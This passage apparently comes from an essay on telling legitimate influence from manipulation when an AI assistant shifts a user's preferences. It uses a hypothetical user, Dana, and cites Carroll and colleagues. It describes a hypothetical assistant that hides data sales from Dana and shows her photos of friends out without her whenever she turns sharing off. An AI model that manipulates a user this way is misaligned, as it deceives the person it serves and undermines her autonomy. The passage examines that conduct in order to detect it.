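The builder can also keep a frozen copy of the January model and test it on Dana's July choices. A frozen copy can't learn, so if its log loss falls from 0.9 to 0.66, Dana or her circumstances must have changed. She may just go out more in summer. To reduce that problem, the builder can ask her about the same invented evenings in both months, though her answers may differ from what she does on real ones.

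A delayed retest can show whether the change depends on continued use of the assistant. The builder could switch it off for a month, leave sharing off by default, and then ask Dana to choose and rank her values again. If she goes back to putting privacy first, her July answers probably depended heavily on the routine. If she still puts pleasure first, the change has lasted, but this doesn't rule out manipulation, because its effects can last too. She may also keep sharing because her friends no longer phone, in which case the assistant has changed her options as well as her values.

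### When learning and manipulation leave the same record

Dana could have reached July in at least two ways. In the first, the assistant told her about the data sales and helped her find an app that doesn't sell data. She tried sharing with three friends and found she liked it. In the second, the assistant never mentioned the data sales, and whenever she turned sharing off, it showed her photos of friends who were out without her.

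All four safeguards could give the same results in both cases: her January record puts privacy first, most of the comparison group hasn't changed, the frozen model's score has risen, and she still puts pleasure first after a month without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal model: changing the story behind an example without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable or objectionable. Combining the safeguards gives better evidence that the assistant caused a lasting change, but doesn't show whether the change was legitimate.

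To tell the two cases apart, the builder needs a record of what the assistant told Dana, what it left out, and whether refusing was as easy as accepting. The builder can then show her the record and ask whether she still wants to share. If she learns about the data sales and the photographs and changes her mind, that is strong evidence that the assistant misled her. If she still wants to share, that is weaker evidence that it didn't, since even one fluent explanation can sway people's judgements of themselves, and she has used the assistant for six months.

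The builder can also ask Dana in January which kinds of influence she would accept. She might welcome new facts and trial periods but refuse prompts that play on her fear of missing out. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express such preferences, and suggest that adding them might help to capture which influence is legitimate. Dana's rules could go out of date like her other preferences, so she should be able to change them. But if the assistant shows her the photographs while her rule against them still stands, it has broken the rule, and the builder can establish this without deciding whether Dana was right about privacy in January or in July.
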